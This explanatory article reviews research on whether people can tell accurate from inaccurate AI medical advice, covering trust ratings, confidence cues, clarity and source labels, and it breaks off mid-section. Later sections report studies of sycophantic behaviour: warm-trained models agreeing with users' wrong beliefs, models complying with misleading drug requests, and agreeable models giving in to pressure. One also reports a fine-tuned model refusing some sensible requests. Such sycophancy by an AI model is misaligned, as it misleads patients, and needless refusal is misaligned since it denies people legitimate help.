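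In the first of three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about as often as a coin toss, but rated their confidence in these guesses at nearly 4 out of 5. Since readers could not recognise the AI's answers, a general liking for AI can't explain how they rated those answers in the second experiment, where 96 other people saw no information about the source:

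| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would search for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |

In every row, the high-accuracy AI answers did best and the doctors' replies did worst. Only the difference between these two was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would often produce. It was significant for validity, trust and completeness, but not in the last two rows. High- and low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.16) or validity (p = 0.12), and neither did low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' replies.

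A p of 0.16 means that if people trusted good and bad AI answers equally, a gap at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time. The result is compatible with no gap or a modest one, so it doesn't show that people trusted both equally.

In the third experiment, another 100 people rated answers from the same set of 90. Averaged over the experiment's three versions, trust was 4.25 for high-accuracy answers and 4.01 for low-accuracy ones. Participants judged 95% and 88% of them valid, respectively. These modest gaps are almost the same as before, so they probably don't come from chance in who took part.

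The results could still be due to which answers happened to be chosen, because both groups read the same ones. GPT-3 also wrote only one answer to each question, so the high- and low-accuracy answers respond to different questions. If harder questions led to both worse answers and warier readers, trust would fall along with accuracy even if nobody noticed an error.

The third experiment mainly tested labels. At the start, each person read that all the responses came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI, whatever their real source. Trust in the high-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.55 under the "doctor" label and 4.10 under each of the others. Trust in the low-accuracy AI answers averaged 4.09 under "doctor", 3.93 under "AI" and 4.01 under "doctor assisted by AI", and the differences were not significant. For the doctors' own replies, the averages were 4.15, 3.87 and 3.75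 in the same order, and only the difference between "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI" was significant. The labels had no significant effect on whether people thought an answer was valid or would follow it.

Shekar and colleagues conclude that a trusted source and an accurate answer reinforce each other. The gap in trust between good and bad answers was wider under the "doctor" label (0.46) than under the "AI" label (0.17). But only about 33 people saw each label, and the researchers analysed good and bad answers separately. An effect of the same size on both can be significant for good answers and not for bad ones if the ratings of bad answers are noisier.

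### Whether "overtrust" is the right word

The journal *NEJM AI* published this MIT Media Lab research in 2025 under a stronger title, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. According to the lab's summary, participants showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice. Whether this amounts to overtrust depends on how bad the low-accuracy answers were, and many were not very bad.

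The four physicians had each judged whether all the information in an answer was accurate. A "yes" earned 3 points, a "maybe" 2 and a "no" 1, and a total of 9 or below counted as low accuracy. "Maybe" covered information that was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" would therefore count as low accuracy, with a score of 9, even though no physician had found an error in it.

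The published averages show that such mild cases made up most of the group. The combined scores from three of the four physicians, on a scale from 3 to 9, average 7.0 across all 150 answers, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Two "no" grades would bring a score down to 5 or lower. Given that average and standard deviation, at most 25 of the 150 answers can have scored that low, but the low-accuracy group had 66 answers. So for most answers in that group, at most one of the three physicians said the information was wrong.

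The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were grading. They gave the AI's answers an average of 7.0 and the doctors' replies 8.1. Six others, who graded the same material without knowing who wrote what, gave averages of 8.1 and 8.2. Since the two panels scored the doctors almost identically, the second panel wasn't just more generous, and the first probably marked the AI down for being an AI. Some "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been good, and readers would have been right to trust them. Such grading errors would also shrink the measured gap in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers.

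Some of GPT-3's answers were still misleading. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A reader is unlikely to guess from the cautious tone that this reply misses the point.

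The comparison with doctors is also less damning than it sounds, because people who trust a doubtful AI answer as much as a doctor's hasty forum post may not trust it as much as a consultation. The doctors' replies averaged 47 words, some contained typing errors, and one began by repeating the patient's question. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful, not to give the best answer they can. Participants also found the doctors' replies harder to understand (3.97 out of 5, against 4.58 and 4.48 for the AI's), which may largely explain why they trusted them less.

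Participants imagined themselves as the patient and rated their likelihood of seeking care at 3.66 after a low-accuracy answer and 3.56 after a high-accuracy one, which is not a significant difference. Nobody assessed whether the care would have been necessary. These results don't support MIT Media Lab's claim that low-accuracy answers led people to seek unnecessary medical attention.

The data support a weaker claim than the one in the title. Readers were very willing to accept what they read, and they barely distinguished answers physicians liked from those physicians had doubts about. Shekar and colleagues expect this to hold for newer models because those also make mistakes. It may, but newer models write much longer answers and make different mistakes, so readers could easily be better or worse at telling the answers apart.

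### Errors that most readers noticed

Denecke and Gabarron used cruder errors. They had an AI tool, Genspark, write three chatbot answers to each of five health complaints, and one of the three was inaccurate. In August 2025, 115 adults, most of them from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read all 15 answers. They rated each one on a seven-point scale for whether the advice seemed accurate, whether the chatbot sounded confident, whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

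In the researchers' statistical model, trust was 2.0 points lower for inaccurate advice. Age, gender, confidence in understanding health information and earlier use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference. (None of the four statements mentions trust, so the model's "trust" may be one of the other ratings under a new name. Willingness to follow the advice shows almost the same gap.)

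| Complaint | Agreed that the right answers were accurate | Agreed that the wrong answer was accurate | Disagreed that the wrong answer was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 83% | 27% | 42% |
| Rash | 76% | 22% | 58% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 75% | 36% | 42% |
| Heartburn | 74% | 11% | 77% |
| Child with high fever | 68% | 17% | 71% |

Few participants believed the wrong answer about heartburn, which was to ignore it because "Heartburn is never dangerous". More than a third agreed that the wrong answer about the headache was accurate. That answer attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water, which is advice a friend might give.

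Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily for chest pain and a child's fever than for rashes and heartburn, because they know the first two are dangerous. Their results fit this only for fever. Participants rejected the wrong heartburn answer most often, and the wrong chest pain answer was one of the two they rejected least. Each complaint had only one wrong answer, so the wording of that answer may well have affected rejection more than the complaint did.

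Several features of the design probably enlarged the gap. Going by the paper's numbering, the wrong answer was always the second of the three on each complaint, and everyone saw the answers in the same order. A participant would therefore have read an accurate answer about chest pain, then an inaccurate one, then another accurate one, and could go back to change a rating. Participants could use the first answer to judge the second. They may also have become more critical as they went on. They rejected the wrong answers on the last two complaints more often than the earlier ones, but they also agreed less often with the right answers in the second half (an average of 71%, compared with 79% in the first half).

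Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves against standard medical knowledge, without a clinician or a comparison with guidelines. This is hardly a problem for the "never dangerous" answer, but it matters more for borderline answers, such as the fever advice that they labelled accurate and 30% of participants thought was inaccurate.

The model estimates the gap in willingness to follow the advice at between 1.9 and 2.1 points. That range is also too narrow, because the model treats the answers as interchangeable although only five were wrong. For individual complaints, the gap runs from 1.4 points for the headache to 2.9 for heartburn. These five gaps give a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.8 points, and even 1.3 points is a large effect.

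The researchers also varied the tone of the answers. Eight were written confidently and seven tentatively, with words such as "probably". Participants rated the two styles about equally confident, at 4.9 out of 7 for the confident answers and 5.0 for the tentative ones. The researchers did not check beforehand that the styles sounded different, so the tentative answers may not have been tentative enough. The confidence ratings did follow accuracy, averaging 5.4 for right answers and 4.0 for wrong ones. Perhaps people who thought an answer was nonsense were reluctant to rate it highly on anything.

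Among the accurate answers, which included one confident and one tentative version for each complaint, willingness to follow the advice was 5.1 for confident wording and 5.2 for tentative wording. Among the wrong answers, it was surprisingly lower for the three confident ones (2.6) than for the two tentative ones (3.7). People might be more willing to follow a wrong answer when it is hedged, but the difference could also come from the subject, because the two tentative errors were about chest pain and headache and the three confident ones were about other complaints.

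Disclaimers had little detectable effect in these data. For the seven answers with a disclaimer, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion, compared with 41% to 89% for the eight without one. The 41% is doubtful because the published shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement on that answer cannot add up to 100%. The highest figure in each group was for a wrong answer, so people seem to have wanted a second opinion mainly when they disliked the answer. Only one of the five wrong answers had a disclaimer, and the wording of the disclaimers varied, so this is a weak test of whether disclaimers protect people from errors.

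### One answer and a fivefold overdose

Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer, so participants could not compare answers. In June 2025 they recruited 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least once a month. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a phone screenshot in which someone asked a chatbot how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or how much labetalol to take for high blood pressure. The study randomly assigned participants to see either a correct or an incorrect answer.

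The correct labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, a usual dose of 200 to 400 mg twice a day, and a maximum for some patients of 1,200 to 2,400 mg a day. The incorrect answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, then 1,000 to 2,000 mg twice a day, and a maximum of 7,400 mg a day. Both ended with the same advice to consult a healthcare professional, and they read alike apart from the numbers.

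Across all three topics, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect ones at 3.63, where 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 "mostly accurate". The effect on trust was half as large as the effect on these accuracy ratings, at d = 0.08. If trust ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen person who had read a correct answer would report more trust than one who had read an incorrect answer about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if correctness had no effect.

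These effects were statistically significant, but a sample this large can detect very small effects, and these make almost no difference to a user. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by the same researchers, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's responses, including 45% who were quite or extremely confident.

People trusted the medical answers less than those on the other two topics, but they were not noticeably more sensitive to errors in them. Among participants who saw some sign of the chatbot's confidence, the analysis detected no difference between topics in how much an answer's correctness affected its perceived accuracy.

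Warren and colleagues then told all participants whether the chatbot had been right. The difference in trust rose to d = 1.94, meaning that someone who had read a correct answer would report more trust than someone who had read an incorrect one about 91% of the time. In the group that saw a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 points for incorrect ones.

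I think it is broadly right that people want their trust to follow accuracy and lack only the information, but the second rating was an easy test of this. Participants saw a screen that explicitly labelled the answer incorrect and were asked to rate their trust again in light of that, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. People don't get such a correction in ordinary use. The question also asked about trust in the chatbot's responses in general, not in this one. A single error is little evidence about a chatbot's overall reliability, so a fall of 1.4 points on a five-point scale may be too much.

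### Confidence labels and source icons

In the same experiment, most participants saw an indicator meant to help them judge the answer. Some saw a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label under the text, either plain or in a prominent bubble. Others saw a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons combined with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree". A control group saw only the answer.

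The type of indicator mattered very little. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted it slightly more with the plain confidence label (d = 0.13) or the source icons (d = 0.16) than with the percentage. Trust with each indicator did not differ significantly from trust with no indicator, and perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between any two conditions. Once people knew whether the answer was right, the effect of the indicators on trust disappeared.

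The level of confidence the indicator expressed made more difference. People rated the accuracy of answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The same group rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62. The confidence level therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was correct.

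In a real product, the confidence label would presumably have some connection to accuracy, so its influence could do some good. But it could also do harm, because when the answer turned out to be wrong, people who had seen high confidence lost more trust than people who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that developers should err on the side of low confidence. That would limit the loss of trust, but if every answer carried the same cautious label, the labels could no longer help people judge which answers were more likely to be right.

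Part of the difficulty is that people interpret the confidence indicator differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was correct, some took it as the share of the answer that was correct, and one thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the facts, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

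### What the acceptance rates imply for 1,000 answers

Two of the experiments provide enough data to separate sensitivity from leniency. For Shekar and colleagues, accepting an answer means judging it valid, so H is 95% and F is 87%:

d′ = 1.64 − 1.13 ≈ 0.5

c = −(1.64 + 1.13) ÷ 2 ≈ −1.4

For Denecke and Gabarron, accepting an answer means agreeing that it is accurate. Participants did so in 865 of 1,150 judgments of right answers (75%) and 130 of 575 judgments of wrong ones (23%):

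d′ = 0.67 − (−0.74) ≈ 1.4

c = −(0.67 − 0.74) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0

The first group could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones and accepted nearly all of them. The second group could tell them apart moderately well and was not biased toward accepting or rejecting answers.

Suppose people apply these rates to a chatbot that gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right.

| | Rates from Shekar and colleagues | Rates from Denecke and Gabarron |
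|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 87 | 23 |
| Right answers not endorsed (of 900) | 45 | 225 |
| Good decisions (of 1,000) | 868 | 752 |

The more discerning readers make fewer good decisions. They catch 64 more errors but doubt 180 more correct answers, because correct answers are so common. They are still better off if accepting one error does more than about three times as much harm as needlessly doubting one correct answer (180 ÷ 64 ≈ 2.8). That is surely the case for advice about chest pain, but it may not be for a question about which vitamins are in spinach.

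Under both sets of rates, a reader's doubt is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Of the 302 answers that the discerning readers do not endorse, 225 are right, and of the 58 that the lenient readers reject, 45 are right. With a chatbot this accurate, an answer that a reader doubts is still right about three times out of four, so doubt alone is a reason to check the answer but not a reason to do the opposite of what it advises.

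These figures are rough, and some of the contrast comes from the response options. Shekar and colleagues offered only "yes" and "no", while Denecke and Gabarron also allowed a neutral response, which the calculation treats as not accepting. If neutral counts as accepting, H becomes 86% and F 42%, which changes c from 0.0 to about −0.45 but leaves d′ almost unchanged at 1.3. The difference in sensitivity between the two experiments is therefore more robust than the difference in leniency.

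Pooling everyone's judgments also hides differences between people, which usually makes d′ too low. If every reader had a d′ of 1.4, but half were very lenient (c = −1) and half very sceptical (c = 1), together they would accept 67% of right answers and 33% of wrong ones, giving a pooled d′ of about 0.9. The actual spread of thresholds in the two experiments could be smaller or larger.

d′ also varies between answers. In the data from Denecke and Gabarron, it runs from 1.0 for headache to 1.9 for heartburn, so a different set of five errors could have given a noticeably different overall d′. The true d′ for Shekar and colleagues might be zero, because the difference between 95% and 87% was not statistically significant. It might also be well above 0.5, because many of their low-accuracy answers were not really wrong.

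Extrapolating to 1,000 answers also assumes that people keep the same threshold, although errors were much more common in the experiments. A third of the answers in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment were wrong.

### Why the gaps differ

The three experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributes. The most likely main cause is how obvious the errors were. A reader can notice that "never dangerous" is bad advice just by knowing that symptoms can be serious, but needs to know the correct dose to notice that 500 mg of labetalol is too much. Many of the doubtful answers from GPT-3 contained no definite error, only advice that was incomplete or might not fit the patient.

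The chance to compare answers must have helped too. Participants in the experiment by Denecke and Gabarron read three answers about each complaint, and when two agree and the third does not, the third looks suspicious even to someone who knows no medicine. Shekar and colleagues showed participants ten answers, but to ten different questions, so an answer about taping fingers didn't help them judge one about emphysema. Participants who saw a single screenshot had nothing to compare it with.

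Prior knowledge matters too, and the clearest evidence comes from comparing laypeople with doctors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes an experiment there in which people made diagnoses with help from an LLM that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Laypeople followed the explanations whether the AI was right or wrong, as one would expect of readers with little knowledge to check them against.

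But knowledge helps people catch errors only if they use it. In the physics question from Warren and colleagues, the wrong answer multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing, which anyone who remembered Newton's second law could have caught. The wrong advice on the snake plant was to water it every day, which drowns it. Many more people must know these things than know the dose of labetalol, yet the analysis found no sign that participants noticed these errors more often. Warren and colleagues suggest that participants had little reason to engage with the answers because they did not have to do anything afterwards. A parent choosing a dose for a feverish child would have a far stronger motive to look closely.

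## The features of an answer that raise trust

A reader who can't check a dose of labetalol can still see how long an answer is, how clearly it reads, how sure and how kind it sounds, and whether it matches what they already thought. Any of these features may raise trust, but a feature helps the reader only if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones:

contribution to the trust gap = rise in trust from the feature × (share of right answers that have it − share of wrong answers that have it)

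Suppose neat formatting raises trust by half a point on a five-point scale. If 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers have it, it adds nothing to the trust gap and simply makes people trust everything more. If only 50% of wrong answers have it, it adds 0.2 points. A feature that is more common in wrong answers shrinks the gap. (The formula assumes that the feature raises trust equally in right and wrong answers.)

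### Length and confident wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States how likely an LLM's answers were to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers. The questions came from trivia quizzes or from exams in ten subjects, including high school physics and world history, so they were not mainly about health or the kind of thing a patient would ask. But because participants stated probabilities, the researchers could compare trust with accuracy directly.

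In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default:

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Calibration error, people | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Area under the curve, people | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Area under the curve, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

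Calibration error is the average distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, with more weight on probabilities that people gave more often. An error of 0.26 means people's estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average. On the exam questions, the estimates were mostly too high. People's area under the ROC curve was a little above 0.5, the value for random guessing.

The rows for the models use the probability that each model internally assigned to its own answer, which users don't normally see. This probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did. It therefore contained useful information about the model's reliability, most of which was missing from the explanations.

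The choice of questions may exaggerate how much people overestimate LLMs. Steyvers and colleagues included many questions on which the model's internal confidence was low. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the full set of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time would have slightly underestimated its accuracy on the full set but greatly overestimated it in the experiment. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, though, because the selection lowered its accuracy only from 51% to 50%.

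In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations of three lengths for another 179 people. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People thought an answer was more likely to be correct when its explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word statements.

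Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. People who can say a lot about a subject often know something about it, but for LLMs the link between length and accuracy is weak. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that every extra 100 characters in an answer was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower, on tests that included medical exam questions. At that rate, an answer with 80 more words would be wrong about 1.6 percentage points less often.

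Confident wording had a strong effect too. People gave much lower probabilities when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure", with "I am somewhat sure" in between. Denecke and Gabarron found little effect of tone on readers of medical advice, probably because the tentative answers in their study expressed doubt less openly.

Unlike length, confident wording can be made informative. Steyvers and colleagues selected the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared only on answers to which the model gave a low probability. The area under the curve for people's judgments in these cases was between 0.65 and 0.69. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average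 over all possible cut-offs was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still better than the 0.59 with ordinary explanations.

However, better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. In the exam experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants had only their own knowledge to rely on, whereas a patient who doubts an answer for good reason can call a pharmacist.

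Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound surer than they should. First, developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models may learn to write convincingly whether or not the answer is right. Second, an LLM writes one piece of text at a time, choosing each to fit what came before, so once it has stated an answer, it tends to give reasons for it.

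### Clear writing

Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than doctors' replies and also trusted them more. It is harder to tell whether clear writing is a sign of accuracy, because someone has to judge the medical content separately. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had physicians judge the content of answers to questions about type 2 diabetes.

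Researchers first studied 21 patients in China who already used AI tools for their diabetes, and gathered 784 questions that patients had asked. Seven physicians then chose 66 of the questions and scored four chatbots' answers for accuracy, safety, clarity, completeness and practical usefulness. The patients did not score the answers, so the scores are evidence of the physicians' judgment, not of lay trust.

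Patients and physicians complained about different things. The patients gave AI tools 9.1 out of 10 for convenience, but 5.6 for personalisation and 5.1 for psychological support. They disliked the robotic tone and generic advice such as "eat a balanced diet". The physicians found answers that mixed up different classes of drugs, failed to distinguish oral from injectable medicines, or left out follow-up instructions. Patients need no medical knowledge to notice a robotic tone, but most would miss a mix-up between drugs unless they already knew the drugs.

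Clarity and accuracy went together to some extent. ChatGPT scored highest on all five criteria, so a patient who picked the clearest of the four chatbots would also have picked the most accurate. The match was imperfect among the lower-scoring chatbots. DeepSeek's answers were often accurate but disjointed. Baidu's ERNIE Bot gave relatively practical instructions in a colloquial style that came across as empathetic, but some instructions were inappropriate and its facts were unreliable where safety was at stake.

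Clear writing is less useful for judging a single answer when the chatbot always writes well. The physicians scored the four chatbots' answers to basic factual questions at an average of 99 out of 120, and their answers to one group of medication questions at 88. If a chatbot writes equally smoothly about both, patients can't tell from its style that the medication advice is weaker.

### Advice that fits what people already believe

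Readers without medical training can still compare an answer with their own opinions about medicine. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) tested how much this matters. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for health advice. Participants read that the advice came from a human nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT.

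In two of the conversations, the advice was either what most people would expect or, according to the researchers, accurate but counterintuitive. Someone with chest discomfort was told either to go to the emergency room at once, or that a heart attack was unlikely in their case and they should treat acid reflux. Someone with high cholesterol was told either to cut down on saturated fat, or that full-fat dairy was fine if they ate fewer carbohydrates.

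| Average rating | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Whether to follow it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| From the human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| From the "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| From ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |

People found the expected advice more credible regardless of who supposedly gave it. The difference was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for cholesterol (0.20). Presenting the AI as a specialist made no significant difference overall, although people sceptical of medicine rated the "AI nurse" as slightly more competent than others did.

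Landrum and colleagues conclude that the content of a message matters more than its source. Content did matter more to whether people thought the advice should be followed, making a difference of 0.28 points compared with the human nurse's advantage of about 0.15. But content and source had about the same effect on credibility.

I doubt intuition explains the whole effect. The counterintuitive advice about chest discomfort was also the less cautious advice. A missed heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary trip to hospital, so it was reasonable to want more convincing before accepting it. The counterintuitive advice about cholesterol conflicts with the usual recommendation to limit saturated fat, so some people who doubted it may have been remembering what their doctor told them.

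The third conversation, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, tested whether people prefer advice that matches their politics. In this experiment they showed no such preference, and both Democratic and Republican voters found a conservative-leaning version less credible than a neutral one. But the typical participant saw no political bias in any version, so the slant may have been too faint for a proper test.

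Patients' expectations can also lead them to favour wrong advice. In India, doctors often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, against clinical guidelines, and many patients have come to expect them. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. In each pair, both chatbots made the same correct diagnosis. One recommended treatment that followed the guidelines, such as rest and fluids for the cold, while the other recommended antibiotics, an antidiarrhoeal drug or an injection, as local doctors often do.

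Of the participants, 54% said they would accept the guideline-breaking advice for at least two of the three illnesses. This is not significantly different from an even split, so the paper's claim that most users reject guideline advice is too strong. The difference by education is clearer, with 64% of people with a degree preferring the chatbot that followed the guidelines, compared with 28% of those who had not studied beyond grade 12.

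Some participants did not regard rest as treatment. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor who sent them home without a tablet. Others called the chatbot that overprescribed smarter, more human or more empathetic, although the conversations were nearly identical apart from the treatment. People may therefore see empathy in advice because they like it, as well as trusting advice because it seems empathetic.

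Raghunath and colleagues then added a short explanation to the guideline advice and showed the conversations to another 100 people. In the toddler's case, the chatbot explained that antidiarrhoeal medicine can work quickly but is not recommended for children under two. This time, 85% preferred the chatbot that followed the guidelines.

This is encouraging for anyone giving unwelcome but correct advice. However, the explanations told participants what was wrong with the other chatbot's treatment, and that chatbot gave no reasons for it. A fluent argument for antibiotics might have worked just as well, as explanations of wrong diagnoses did with laypeople in the Columbia experiment.

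### Warmth and agreement

Patients often tell a chatbot what they think is wrong with them, and the chatbot may simply agree. Ibrahim and colleagues define this behavior, called sycophancy, as affirming a user's stated belief whether or not it is correct. If people trust answers that fit their beliefs, a sycophantic chatbot could gain their trust by agreeing with a mistaken self-diagnosis.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether training a model to sound warm makes this worse. They took 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite them with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, and gave the original and warm versions the same questions:

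| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures average four sets of questions. On the medical exam questions alone, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the originals'. Training on replies rewritten in a cold style did no comparable harm, so the training process itself is an unlikely cause. Nearly all the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the problem.

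In a summary with the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might reply that coughing is "an interesting response" and entertain the idea.

Models can also go along with a false assumption without any special training. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on requests that treated two names for the same drug as two different drugs. For example, a patient might ask why acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. All five models could match the names almost perfectly when asked directly, yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 misleading requests.

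The problem could be partly fixed. When the prompt allowed the model to refuse and reminded it to recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and correctly explained why. After further training on 300 examples, GPT-4o mini's refusals of similar requests about cancer drugs rose from 12% to 100%, but the model also refused 5 of 20 sensible requests. These models are now old, and current ones may resist such requests much better.

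Neither study measured whether users trusted the answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) did, but in conversations about policy. It compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one told to be mildly agreeable, one told to be extremely agreeable, and a default with no such instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the version told to prioritize accuracy was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the extremely agreeable version 9%.

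The researchers then had 200 people discuss questions such as a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. People found the version told to be accurate less trustworthy than the default, and less respectful and satisfying than any of the others. Disagreement seems to have lowered trust, but people did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the default. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest benefit from extra agreement. The default was already fairly agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test.

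People may trust a chatbot less when they notice it flattering them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire about sycophantic chatbots and found that people who saw a chatbot as obsequious tended to trust it less. Those who saw it as enthusiastic trusted it more, and seeing it as uncritically agreeable was unrelated to trust.

Existing research does not fully show that warmth and agreement make people trust wrong medical advice. Experiments with medical content show that these qualities can reduce accuracy, but the evidence about trust comes from conversations on other subjects. Trust may work differently in medical conversations, because someone who wants to know whether a lump is dangerous may welcome a correction more than someone defending an opinion about plastics.

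### When a cue helps and when it misleads

A cue is useful when it tracks accuracy. Developers can make a chatbot's wording a useful cue by having it reflect the chatbot's internal confidence. An answer's agreement with the reader's beliefs is better evidence of accuracy when the reader is usually right and the chatbot reached its answer independently.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as "see a doctor today" and "wait", and a chatbot picks the right one 90% of the time. If the reader's own first guess is right 60% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently, then they are both right in 54% of cases and both wrong in 4%. When they agree, the chatbot is right 93% of the time (54 ÷ 58). The same calculation gives the other figures:

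| | Chatbot is right when it agrees with the reader | Chatbot is right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Reader right 60% of the time | 93% | 86% |
| Reader right 30% of the time | 79% | 95% |
| Reader right 60% of the time, but the chatbot gives in to half of their objections | 72% | 86% |

In the top row, agreement is a good but weak sign. The reader is usually better off following the chatbot even when it disagrees with them. Trust can also help in practice. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more gave more accurate answers when the chatbot was correct.

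The middle row describes a common misconception, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds. In this case, surprising advice is more likely to be right than familiar advice, so a reader who trusts what fits their beliefs will trust the wrong answers more.

In the bottom row, the reader says what they think, and the chatbot switches to their view in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. Its overall accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, and it is now less likely to be right when it agrees with the reader than when it disagrees. The reader can avoid some of this by asking the question without first giving their own answer.

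## The same advice labelled as coming from a doctor or an AI

Readers also judge advice by who they think wrote it. To measure how much this matters, researchers show everyone the same text and change only its stated author. They assign people to the labels at random and compare the average ratings:

label effect = average trust with the "doctor" label − average trust with the "AI" label

Both groups read the same words, so the advice is equally accurate, clear and long for both. Any difference in trust that isn't due to chance must come from what people believe about the author.

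Readers can reasonably let the label affect how much they trust the advice. Someone who can't check a dose has good reason to ask who recommended it, and if doctors were right more often than chatbots, knowing the author would help the reader judge whether the dose is correct. Readers may also want an author who can be held responsible for mistakes.

### Three labels for the same advice

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform. In each, a patient asked one question, about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, reflux disease or giving up smoking, and received one reply. Depending on their group, participants were told that the replies came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the replies and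 a physician had edited and checked them, so only the third label was accurate.

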